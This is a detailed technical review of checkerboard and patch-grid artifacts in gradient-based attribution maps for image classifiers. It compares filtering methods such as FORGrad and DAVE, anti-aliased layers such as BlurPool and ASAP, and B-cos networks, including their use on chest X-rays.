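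*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) measures the effect of increasing resolution in stages when optimizing images for a model that predicts brain responses. The study targets a face-selective brain region and divides its response by the average of the other regions. This ratio was 3.59 when optimization started at full resolution and 13.33 when it progressed from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels. Holding back fine detail at the start therefore made the image more selective as well as smoother. In greyscale, which left less room for high-frequency texture, the three stages were not clearly better than a single run at 64 pixels.

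Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualize units inside Stable Diffusion, which generates a compressed version of an image and then decodes it into pixels. They optimize the compressed version directly, partly because backpropagating through the decoder would add more checkerboard gradients and be about ten times slower. Early layers gave clear images even without all the remedies, which they attribute to the gradient's short path.

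For a deeper layer, they compared the remedies one at a time by eye. Dividing the gradient's spectrum by frequency improved or matched nearly every result, although one channel lost colour detail. Total variation and gradient blurring helped for ordinary channels but worsened the results for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed channels into more specific features. The final settings for those features therefore use neither.

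No combination worked from random noise, so the optimization had to start from an image the generator had made with the target feature amplified. That starting image can influence the result. For a feature that otherwise produced human figures, one of three settings gave only plain images resembling the starting image.

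## Filtering the gradient of an unchanged network

The simplest way to remove a checkerboard pattern from a gradient image is to filter the finished gradient and leave the network unchanged, but this can also remove a pattern that the network has learned. Suppose two networks both produce the gradient 0, 1, 0, 1. In one, the gradient comes from a layer with the kernel (0, 1) and a stride of 2, which ignores the first pixel in each pair. In the other, a layer without strides has learned the weights 0, 1, 0, 1 because stripes in that position help distinguish two classes. Averaging each pair gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 for both networks. Any filter that uses only the gradient would also give both networks the same result, because its input is the same.

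The filtered values are also wrong for both networks. Raising the first pixel by 1 leaves the score unchanged, whereas the filtered gradient predicts a rise of 0.5. They do answer a different question correctly. If f is the network, x the photograph and B a symmetric filter, then B∇f(x) is the exact gradient, at z = x, of

f(x + B(z − x)).

The filtered gradient describes how the score would respond if every change to the photograph were blurred before reaching the network. Researchers have mostly judged whether it is a good substitute by scoring the resulting maps.

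### Insertion and deletion scores

The most common scores use an attribution map to rank the pixels of a photograph. For the deletion score, a program replaces pixels with a baseline value such as black, a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class probability after each step. For the insertion score, it starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the average of the recorded probabilities, or the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. Muzellec and colleagues therefore define a map's faithfulness as its insertion score minus its deletion score.

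Suppose four pixels contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to a probability of 0.8:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 (average 0.125) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 (average 0.675) | 0.55 |
| Smallest contribution first | 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0 (average 0.475) | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 (average 0.325) | −0.15 |

Only the order of the pixels matters, so a filter can change the score only by reordering them. In a real network, the pixels' contributions don't simply add up, so removing a solid patch can have a very different effect from removing the same number of scattered pixels.

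A third score, μ-Fidelity, sets random groups of pixels to the baseline and measures how well the resulting drop in the class score correlates with the attribution the map gives each group.

### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, splits the gradient into waves with a Fourier transform, discards those above a cut-off frequency and reassembles the rest. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient instead of the original. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off by trying values from 224 (no filtering) down to nearly zero on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keeping the one with the highest average faithfulness. They did this separately for every combination of network and attribution method, then scored the results on 1,280 other photographs.

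Several of the methods they filtered combine many gradients. Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph, while VarGrad takes their variance and SquareGrad the average of their squares. For comparison, RISE uses no gradients at all. It hides random parts of the photograph thousands of times and credits the pixels that were visible when the probability was high. These are the results for ResNet50:

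| Method | Faithfulness | With FORGrad | μ-Fidelity | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| RISE | 0.41 | | 0.34 | |

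RISE has the highest faithfulness, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 seconds for filtered SmoothGrad and less than one second for the filtered plain gradient. Filtering improves a map's performance on insertion and deletion with little extra computation.

### Whether the discarded variation was noise

Muzellec and colleagues go further and conclude that the variation they filtered out is uninformative, but they tuned the cut-off on the same score that they report. Testing on new photographs guards against a cut-off that suits only particular images, but not against one that exploits a quirk of the score. Some improvement was also built in because "no filtering" was among the options, so the chosen filter could not score worse than no filtering on the photographs used for tuning. On new photographs it occasionally did, as with VarGrad. On another network, ConvNeXt, filtering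 lowered the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

The filter can also remove far more detail than is needed to eliminate a checkerboard. In one of their examples, the best cut-off was 10. They give the unit as cycles per image, but a 224-pixel image can hold at most 112 cycles in each direction, so the scale is uncertain. If the unit is correct, a cut-off of 10 removes every wave shorter than about 22 pixels and keeps less than 1% of all waves. A checkerboard that repeats every two pixels is at 112 cycles, and one that repeats every four pixels is at 56. A narrow filter could remove these and leave most other detail. Testing such a filter would show how much of the gain comes from removing the grid, but their comparison does not include one. The best cut-off also varied between attribution methods on the same network, even though the network's strides are the same for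 every method.

The results for VarGrad and SquareGrad are hard to reconcile with the idea that the checkerboard is what lowers the scores. If a gradient is typically twice as large at even pixels as at odd ones, its square is typically four times as large, so squaring makes the unevenness worse. Yet both methods scored 0.36 without a filter, and filtering improved neither score. Perhaps irregular changes of sign, which squaring removes, lower the other methods' scores more than the checkerboard does.

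The gains also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of a constant, filtering raised SmoothGrad's score only from 0.18 to 0.21. The plain gradient's score still improved a good deal, but only because its insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Filtering made the map better at identifying pixels that are enough to recognize the object, but no better at identifying those whose removal does the most damage. This may be because a smooth map restores pixels in solid patches, and a patch showing a dog's face is probably easier to recognize than the same number of pixels scattered over the dog.

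Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the fine variation reflects abrupt changes in the network's own response. In experiments on three image collections, with ten random starts each, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. On average, a sharper bend gave gradients with more fine variation. In their view, a smoothed map explains a smoother substitute for the network. They call the difference in average frequency between the original and smoothed maps the "explanation gap".

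Their experiment changed the ReLUs but not the strides, so it is better evidence about irregular variation than about a fixed grid. The gap also measures how much fine variation a method removes, not how much that variation mattered to the prediction.

### Checks with random maps and random weights

A smooth map might score well simply because it is smooth. To test this, Muzellec and colleagues made 1,000 maps that each contained one smooth blob at a random position, and 1,000 more with the blob's values scattered over the image:

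| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scattered values | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

The blobs had slightly lower faithfulness than the scattered maps, so smoothness alone doesn't raise the score, which counts in FORGrad's favour. But a random blob often misses the object, whereas a filtered gradient is likely to be a smooth map roughly centred on it. A blob in the middle of every photograph would be a harder test, because ImageNet objects are usually large and central. For a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculated chance of 59% that a random point falls inside the box around the object.

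μ-Fidelity strongly favours fine variation, even in maps that contain no information about the network. Muzellec and colleagues use this bias to explain why filtering barely changed that score. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves them with little independent support for the filter. They also found that filtering made most maps more stable when they added noise to the photograph, though blurring two maps tends to make them more alike in any case.

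They also repeated a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checks whether the attribution map changes. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient passes and Guided Backpropagation fails. FORGrad changed neither result.

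Passing the test shows that the filtered map still depends on the learned weights, but the test doesn't assess the part that the filter removed. A map can also pass while containing a checkerboard that comes from the architecture, as long as the rest of the map changes. Guided Backpropagation failed even though its faithfulness without a filter was 0.31, well above the plain gradient's 0.18. A map can therefore score well on insertion and deletion while being almost independent of what the network has learned.

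### A comparison from October 2026

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, included FORGrad in a comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They report that it improves three gradient methods on ResNet50. However, the unfiltered scores in that comparison are identical to their averages over four networks, and their separate results for ResNet50 are higher:

| Method | Unfiltered, average of four networks | Unfiltered, ResNet50 | With FORGrad |
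|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.396 | 0.308 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.389 | 0.354 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.407 |

If the filtered scores are also averages over four networks, FORGrad slightly improved all three methods. If they are for ResNet50, as labeled, FORGrad made two of the three worse. Either way, the plain gradient's score did not rise by nearly the 0.10 that Muzellec and colleagues found.

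The absolute scores of the two studies are not comparable. Møller and colleagues started insertion from a blurred photograph, and their unfiltered gradient scored 0.396 on ResNet50, against 0.18 in the earlier study. Their own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce rankings with high insertion scores and low deletion scores, and it reached a faithfulness of 0.607 on ResNet50. Ra-NEM's ranking, like FORGrad's cut-off, is tuned to the same measure used to evaluate it, so this result shows how far direct optimization can raise the score.

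### Why SmoothGrad keeps the grid

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the gradients at each pixel. Despite its name, it does not average neighbouring pixels. In a linear network, the gradient is the same for every copy, so averaging leaves a gradient of 2, 1, 2, 1 unchanged.

In a network with ReLUs, the noise switches some of them on and off, and averaging can actually make a grid more regular. Take the kernel (1, 1, 1) at stride 2, with ReLUs that pass the upstream gradient 1, 0, 1, 1 for the original photograph. Suppose that with noise, each ReLU is on in three quarters of the copies:

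| | Upstream gradient | Gradient at six neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Average over noisy copies | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5, 0.75, 1.5, 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 |

The irregular variation has disappeared, leaving only a checkerboard. This may help explain why SmoothGrad gained the most from FORGrad's filter in the main ResNet50 results.

What SmoothGrad does smooth is the network's response to changes in a pixel's value. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse this response in terms of frequency, where a high frequency ω means that the score changes rapidly as one pixel gets brighter. Taking the gradient emphasizes high frequencies and adding noise suppresses them. When the gradients are squared before averaging, the combined weight is proportional to

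ω² · e^(−8π²σ²ω²),

where σ is the strength of the noise. The weight peaks at a frequency proportional to 1/σ, so each noise level emphasizes a different band. They prove that two noise levels can rank the same pixels in contradictory orders. The noise level is therefore a choice that can affect the explanation, much like FORGrad's cut-off.

### The patch grid in vision transformers

FORGrad helped vision transformers less than convolutional networks. On a ViT, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.09 to 0.10 and SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17, while VarGrad's fell from 0.16 to 0.15. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that transformers have smoother gradients because they lack max pooling and striding. But the layer that cuts the image into patches is a strided convolution, with a stride of 16 in ViT-B/16.

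Although this layer's overlap is even, its gradient generally isn't. Within each patch, the gradient is a sum of the layer's learned kernels, each multiplied by one upstream value. If neighbouring patches have similar upstream values, the same combination of kernels repeats every 16 pixels. If the values differ, the gradient can jump at the patch boundary, because no later step of the backward pass blends the patches.

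*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compared a ViT-B/16 with two ResNets, using maps that show which pixels link a test image to a training image. The transformer's maps consistently had a visible patch structure. The study attributes this to the patch layer and notes that values often look uniform within a patch after the colour channels are summed. It also describes the gradients as independent within each patch, but this is true only of the last backward step. Before that step, the transformer's attention layers mix information from all patches.

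A low-pass filter is poorly suited to removing this grid. The pattern repeats every 16 pixels, or 14 times across a 224-pixel image, so a filter that removes it also removes all detail finer than a patch. This could be another reason filtering helped less here.

A method that works on a ResNet may not work on a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues ranked 13 attribution methods on each of eight networks, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. SmoothGrad raised the share of attribution inside the object's outline from 0.30 to 0.40 on ViT-B/16, but only from 0.44 to 0.46 on ResNet-50. A random map would score 0.18. SmoothGrad can evidently improve a transformer's map even if it leaves the patch grid in place.

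### DAVE

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) observed patch grids in SmoothGrad maps of several vision transformers and designed a method to suppress them. Many transformer layers, such as attention, multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. The ordinary gradient includes the effect of changing this factor, so DAVE first changes the backward pass to hold the factor fixed. For example, a layer that multiplies x by itself turns an input of 3 into 9. The ordinary gradient at that input is 6, while DAVE keeps only the factor 3.

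DAVE then repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. add random noise to the photograph;
2. flip it horizontally half the time, rotate it by up to 20 degrees and shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height;
3. run the modified backward pass and undo the movement on the resulting map.

Finally, it averages the maps and multiplies the result by the photograph. In the small example, multiplying 3 by 3 recovers the output of 9. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributes to the output, whereas a gradient shows how the output would change if a pixel changed.

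Averaging over shifts works like jitter in feature visualization, so it can weaken the grid while preserving fine detail that moves with the photograph. In a 224-pixel image, the shifts reach 22 pixels in each direction, more than the width of a patch. With 50 random shifts, about 14% of the grid's strength would typically remain.

To test the maps, Wróbel and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell in the correct quarter. An even spread would give 25%. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad scored 34.3%, the best earlier method 58.4% and DAVE 60.2%. On DeiT-III, a related network, DAVE scored 65.8% and the best earlier method 53.8%. DAVE also did best when they deleted pixels from least to most important, the reverse of the usual deletion test, and measured how long the class probability stayed high.

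These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the grid, because the modified backward pass, the shifts and the noise are not scored separately. A figure shows the map after each stage, but only for visual comparison. The ablations cover the number of samples, the range of rotations and the strength of the noise. The scores did not improve further beyond 50 samples, and the networks' predictions changed relatively little for rotations within 20 degrees.

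There is some indirect evidence that the patch layer matters. Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on two versions of B-cos, a type of transformer designed to provide its own explanations. On the four-photograph test, DAVE scored 4.3 percentage points higher than B-cos's own explanations for the ordinary version, but only 0.8 points higher for a version that processes the image with convolutions first. The second version's own explanations already scored higher, though, which left less room for improvement.

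Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the network's behavior. They remove the patterns because they are much the same for every image and so explain little about any particular prediction. Removing them is reasonable when asking which part of a photograph looks like a dog, but some predictions depend on how the photograph is positioned relative to the grid.

*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes such a case in models that answer questions about images. The model is given a picture of coloured squares in a regular grid and must report the grid's size. When the edges of the squares coincide with the edges of the patches, each patch contains a single colour. As the squares grow, the model's accuracy falls at regular intervals. An ordinary gradient describes the network at the alignment where it fails. DAVE would average that alignment with many others in which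 the squares' edges fall inside patches, so its map could highlight edges that the model missed in the original picture.

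## Replacing the strided layers, and whether the explained network is still the same

Researchers can change the strided layers so that the backward pass no longer produces the checkerboard pattern, whereas filtering a finished gradient leaves the cause in place. But the new gradient belongs to a different network. Whether it also explains the original network depends on how closely the two networks agree, which their accuracy does not reliably show.

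Suppose a layer computes 2·x(0) and its replacement computes x(0) + x(1). The outputs are the same whenever the two pixels are equal. For example, two pixels of value 5 give 10 in both cases. But the gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so raising only the first pixel by 1 gives 12 in the original and 11 in the replacement. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a replacement could match the original network's outputs on almost every photograph and still have different gradients, which is where the checkerboard appears.

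### Three ways to change a trained network

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues tested three changes to trained classifiers. They mostly computed attribution maps at hidden layers, because maps at the pixels tend to be noisy and maps at the last convolution lack detail. They did not change the first strided convolution, since it comes before the hidden layers they studied. Their results therefore concern the checkerboard pattern inside the network more than the one in gradient images, although the algebra is the same for both.

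One method changes only the backward pass. At each later strided convolution, the program takes the gradient G that the layer would normally pass back, shifts copies of it by zero or one position in each direction, and averages the four copies. The new value at row i and column j is

¼·[G(i, j) + G(i − 1, j) + G(i, j − 1) + G(i − 1, j − 1)],

which is a 2 × 2 box filter. A constant upstream gradient therefore gives a flat result for any kernel. The repeating values 4, 2, 2, 1 from a 3 × 3 kernel of ones all become 2.25.

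The network's predictions stay exactly the same, but the map may no longer be the gradient of any function. For example, a layer that applies a ReLU to x(0) in a two-pixel image has gradient (1, 0) when x(0) is positive and (0, 0) when it is negative. Averaging the shifted copies, with pixels wrapping around at the ends, changes (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A function with these slopes would rise with x(1) where x(0) is positive and be constant where x(0) is negative, so its two halves could not match along x(0) = 0. SmoothGrad avoids this problem when it averages signed gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. Averaging absolute values breaks this identity.

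Herdt and colleagues' second method instead shifts the input of each strided convolution to get four copies, runs the convolution on each and averages the outputs. Because convolution is linear, this is the same as applying a 2 × 2 box filter and then convolving once, as in Kinoshita and Kiya's design. Kinoshita and Kiya trained their networks with the filter, but Herdt and colleagues added it to networks that were already trained, whose later layers had learned from unblurred maps.

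The third method trains a substitute for each strided convolution, made of two 3 × 3 convolutions at stride 1 with bilinear downsampling between them. With the usual sampling points, bilinear downsampling by a factor of 2 averages each 2 × 2 square, so the backward pass contains a resize-convolution. The substitutes were trained to reproduce the outputs of the layers they replaced while the rest of the network stayed frozen. Each one received its input from the original network during training, but afterwards they all ran together, so their errors could accumulate.

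The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in percent:

| Network | Original | Trained substitutes | Averaged forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29 | 73.12 | 53.25 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 76.05 | 73.00 |
| ResNet50, adversarially robust | 57.89 | 57.86 | 56.10 |

Herdt and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities. For ResNet34, the absolute differences between the original and the version with substitutes, summed over all classes, averaged 0.095. Each network's probabilities sum to 1, so half of this total, about 5% of the probability, moved to other classes. Averaging the forward passes instead moved about 48%.

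The substitutes therefore match closely on ordinary photographs. These figures don't show whether they also match when neighbouring positions change independently, which is where the two layers in the opening example differed. Adding a faint checkerboard to the feature maps and comparing the two networks' responses would test this.

### Smoother maps and worse deletion scores

To measure smoothness, Herdt and colleagues rescaled each map to a standard strength and calculated its total variation. They did this for the gradient, for Integrated Gradients and for DeepLift, a method that traces the difference between a photograph's output and a baseline image's output back through the layers. The table gives the average reduction in total variation:

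| Attribution method | Trained substitutes | Averaged gradients | Averaged forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.6% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| DeepLift | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.6% | 12.2% | 15.7% |

In the published examples, the maps look smooth instead of checkered. Total variation also counts irregular noise and the edges of real structures, so these percentages don't measure how much of the checkerboard remained.

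Insertion and deletion scores gave a less favourable picture. These are the relative changes for DeepLift, averaged over the hidden layers of the ImageNet networks:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained substitutes | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Averaged forward passes | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The deterioration in deletion looks larger in percentages than it is, because deletion scores are much smaller than insertion scores. The best DeepLift scores on ResNet34 were 0.679 for insertion and 0.045 for deletion. From those scores, the substitutes would gain about 0.015 on insertion and worsen by about 0.005 on deletion, which would slightly improve Muzellec and colleagues' combined measure.

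To explain the worse deletion scores, Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels because its strides make some count more than others. Deleting those pixels quickly destroys the prediction. The version with substitutes may rely on the pixels more evenly, so more of them must be deleted before the prediction fails. If this is right, the uneven map showed a real property of the original network, and the smooth map describes a network that no longer has it.

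Averaging the gradients provides a partial check because it leaves the network unchanged. The deletion score worsened even more with averaging, and this cannot be because the network started to rely on its pixels more evenly. The smoothed map must be worse at ranking the most damaging pixels first, as one would expect if the original network's uneven reliance on its pixels is real and averaging hides it.

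Another possible cause, however, is that shifting by zero or one position moves the map by half a position on average. A map taken after the first stage of a ResNet has passed backwards through three such steps, at layers whose positions are 16, 8 and 4 image pixels apart. If all the shifts go the same way, as the published offsets imply, they add up to 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 pixels both horizontally and vertically. In a 224-pixel image, this could put the ranking noticeably out of place, although the insertion score did not get worse. Reversing the last two shifts would reduce the displacement to 2 pixels, and repeating the deletion test would then show whether the displacement mattered.

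The test is also a coarse way to examine this pattern. It deletes image pixels, but the grid is in a hidden map that Herdt and colleagues enlarged to the size of the image. One position after the first stage corresponds to a block of 4 × 4 pixels, and changing that block also affects many neighbouring positions.

Swapping the maps between the two networks would be more informative. If the uneven map gave the better deletion score on the original network and the smooth map gave the better score on the network with substituted layers, the difference would lie in the networks. Herdt and colleagues don't report this test. They did randomize the weights of ResNet34 layer by layer, and the scores generally got worse, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. But even with fully random weights, the deletion score was still slightly better than a random map's, which suggests that the architecture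 also contributes.

Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the averaged gradients first, as they require no training, and then training substitutes if the hidden-layer maps prove useful. This order makes sense because it can avoid unnecessary training. However, averaging gives a blurred map of the network in use, and switching to substitutes removes the blur only by explaining a close copy of that network instead.

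### Networks trained with anti-aliased layers

The problem of explaining a copy disappears if people use the changed network itself. Zhang's BlurPool layer is meant for use in such a network. It replaces a strided convolution and ReLU with a stride-1 convolution, a ReLU, a fixed blur and subsampling. Zhang tested the blurs (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), each applied horizontally and vertically.

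These kernels contain the box filter one, two and four times, so they all keep a constant upstream gradient flat until it reaches the ReLU. When the upstream gradient rises and falls once every ten values, the widest blur leaves an unwanted copy 0.06% as strong as the original, compared with 16% for a single box filter.

BlurPool raised the accuracy of a ResNet50 on ImageNet by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. Zhang also measured how often a network gives the same answer for two shifted copies of a photograph. The three blurs raised this figure by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. In a separate test on a small VGG network without blurring, the feature maps moved exactly with the image until the first subsampling step. After that step they did so only for shifts of two pixels, then four, and the number doubled at each later step. Blurring made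 the maps follow other shifts more closely.

However, Zhang did not change the first strided convolution of the ResNets, because running it at stride 1 on the full image would take too much computation. Each strided layer needs its own correction, so a gradient image from one of these "anti-aliased" networks can still contain a two-pixel pattern. The pattern may be fairly mild, since the layer's 7 × 7 kernel has relatively even overlap.

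Anti-aliasing also does not make a network insensitive to the sampling grid. The current version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports a much smaller improvement from anti-aliasing on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For images unlike the training data, shifting the input by one pixel still had up to a 20% chance of changing an anti-aliased network's top prediction.

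Grabinski and Keuper's method, ASAP, removes fine detail more completely. It converts a feature map into frequencies, multiplies them by a smooth window, keeps only the lower half in each direction, and converts them back into a smaller map. The backward pass puts the small map's frequencies in the middle of a larger spectrum, fills the rest with zeros, and applies the same window. Because it adds zeros around the frequencies instead of between pixels, it creates no shifted copies, even when the upstream gradient varies.

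The window is the difference from FrequencyLowCut pooling, whose abrupt cut-off produces ripples around sharp edges, such as the head of a zebra in one of their examples. With N frequencies and zero frequency in the middle, their window is

H(n) = 25/46 − (21/46)·cos(2πn/N).

The window equals 1 in the middle and about 0.54 at the cut-off points N/4 and 3N/4. If it spans the whole spectrum, as the order of steps suggests, it roughly halves the abrupt drop at those points.

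The ASAP experiments used four types of network, each trained on CIFAR-10 from five random starts. ASAP changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 0.3 points. It raised the accuracy of all four by 0.2 to 3.2 points on images with common defects such as noise or blur. Under a strong multi-step attack, three became more accurate and one became slightly less accurate. These experiments tested robustness, so they don't show whether gradient images became more informative.

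### How a B-cos network provides its own explanation

The B-cos networks that Wróbel and colleagues used for comparison provide a different kind of map. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the usual weighted sum in each unit with

(ŵ·x) · |cos θ|^(B − 1),

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1, θ is the angle between ŵ and the input x, and B is a number that the designer chooses, often 2. The second factor is small unless the input resembles the weights, so training for large outputs pushes the weights to align with useful patterns in the images.

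For a given image, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix whose rows are scaled by the alignment factors. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives a single matrix M(x), and the network's output is M(x)x. The row of M(x) for a class is the explanation for that class. To compute this row, a program starts with a 1 at the class's output and works backwards, multiplying by each layer's alignment factors and then by its transposed weights. For a strided convolution, multiplying by the transposed weights is a transposed convolution, so the row can contain a checkerboard just as a gradient can.

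Multiplying the row by the image element by element gives each pixel's contribution. In convolutional B-cos networks without biases, these contributions sum exactly to the class score. For example, with B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. The row is (0.6, 0), so the contributions are (1.8, 0).

As in DAVE, the calculation holds the input-dependent factor fixed, so the row differs from the gradient, which is (0.984, −0.288) here. The gradient's second value is negative because raising the second pixel makes the input less aligned with the weights. Setting that pixel to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, even though its contribution was zero. The contributions in a map can therefore sum exactly to the output and still fail to predict how the output changes when a pixel is removed.

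Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, converted many standard networks to B-cos versions. Their B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. In a nine-photograph version of the four-photograph test, 90.2% of its positive attribution fell on the right photograph, compared with 11% for an even spread. But they first smoothed the maps with a 15 × 15 kernel. If all the kernel's weights were equal, smoothing would have reduced a two-pixel stripe to a fifteenth of its contrast, so the network could score highly even if the original maps had a strong checkerboard.

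### Anti-aliased B-cos networks on chest X-rays

The pattern became a problem when researchers applied B-cos networks to chest X-rays. The maps from a B-cos ResNet50 had a prominent grid, which could mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease. They replaced the strided downsampling with anti-aliased layers and retrained the networks on two collections of X-rays, one labelled for pneumonia and the other for fourteen abnormalities. Both include boxes that mark the abnormal areas.

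Their main measure, the energy-based pointing game, is the percentage of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes. The first experiments, in 2025, used BlurPool and FrequencyLowCut pooling. For comparison, they also scored an ordinary ResNet50 with LayerCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolution. These are the results for pneumonia:

| Network and map | Plain training | With augmentation and rebalanced classes |
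|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50, LayerCAM | 23.78 | 26.16 |
| B-cos | 11.16 | 15.35 |
| B-cos with FrequencyLowCut pooling | 28.25 | 21.14 |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 21.47 | 25.75 |

The researchers state that the boxes cover 11.65% of the image area. If this figure applies to the pneumonia images, the unmodified B-cos map with plain training did no better than attribution spread evenly over the image. Both anti-aliased layers improved the map greatly, though only one of the four anti-aliased results beat the ordinary network. On the fourteen abnormalities, the effects were small. FrequencyLowCut pooling raised the score from 28.02 to 28.98, and BlurPool lowered it from 30.62 to 29.65.

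A later and larger set of experiments replaced FrequencyLowCut pooling with ASAP and ran every version 15 times, with three random seeds on each of five splits of the data. It also measured box overlap, the area shared by the highlighted region and the box divided by the total area they cover. Each cell gives the scores for unmodified B-cos, BlurPool and ASAP, in that order:

| Network and task | Pointing game | Box overlap |
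|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, pneumonia | 24.1, 20.1, 21.1 | 4.7, 10.6, 9.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base, pneumonia | 18.6, 20.1, 21.9 | 1.4, 2.1, 2.0 |
| ResNet50, abnormalities | 9.4, 9.0, 9.9 | 2.3, 5.4, 5.2 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, abnormalities | 12.3, 14.6, 11.4 | 2.3, 4.6, 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, abnormalities | 13.2, 16.2, 13.4 | 1.6, 4.6, 2.8 |
| DenseNet-121, abnormalities | 6.9, 7.1, 7.2 | 1.9, 4.3, 3.1 |

Box overlap rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The pointing game score rose in eight and fell in four. On the pneumonia task with a ResNet50, which had shown the large improvement in the first experiments, both anti-aliased versions now scored lower than the unmodified one. The unmodified network's score had risen to 24.1 with stronger augmentation, so much of its earlier deficit may have come from how it was trained.

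The effect on a recall version of the pointing game also reversed. In the first experiments, with plain training, the score rose from 62.70 to 78.10 with FrequencyLowCut pooling and to 83.57 with BlurPool. In the later ones it fell slightly in almost every case, for example from 97.7 to 92.3 with BlurPool and to 92.4 with ASAP for the ResNet50 on the fourteen abnormalities. This measure is a weak test of location, since any map without negative values can score 100.

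Anti-aliasing slightly lowered the classifiers' performance. For DenseNet-121 on the fourteen abnormalities, mean average precision fell from 49.0% to 47.5% with BlurPool and 47.7% with ASAP, and recall, the share of abnormalities the network detects, fell from 27.4% to 26.9% and 27.2%, respectively. Switching to B-cos had lowered recall far more, from the ordinary DenseNet's 39.8% to 27.4%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a B-cos ResNet50 fell from 72.2% to 71.3% with BlurPool and 70.7% with ASAP, in a single run of each. BlurPool had improved Zhang's ordinary ResNet50, but that benefit may not carry over to B-cos networks.

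### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and faithful if it shows what the network uses. Overlap with the boxes doctors draw measures plausibility. If a network recognized pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the label, and its overlap with the boxes would be close to zero.

The rise in box overlap could be a purely geometric effect. If a map highlights only every second pixel of every second row in a 10 × 10 box, all 25 highlighted pixels are inside the box, so the pointing game score is 100%, but the overlap is 25%. Spreading each value over a 2 × 2 square raises the overlap to 100% and leaves the pointing game score unchanged, without adding information about what the network uses. This would fit the ResNet50 results, where overlap roughly doubled while the pointing game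 score barely changed or fell.

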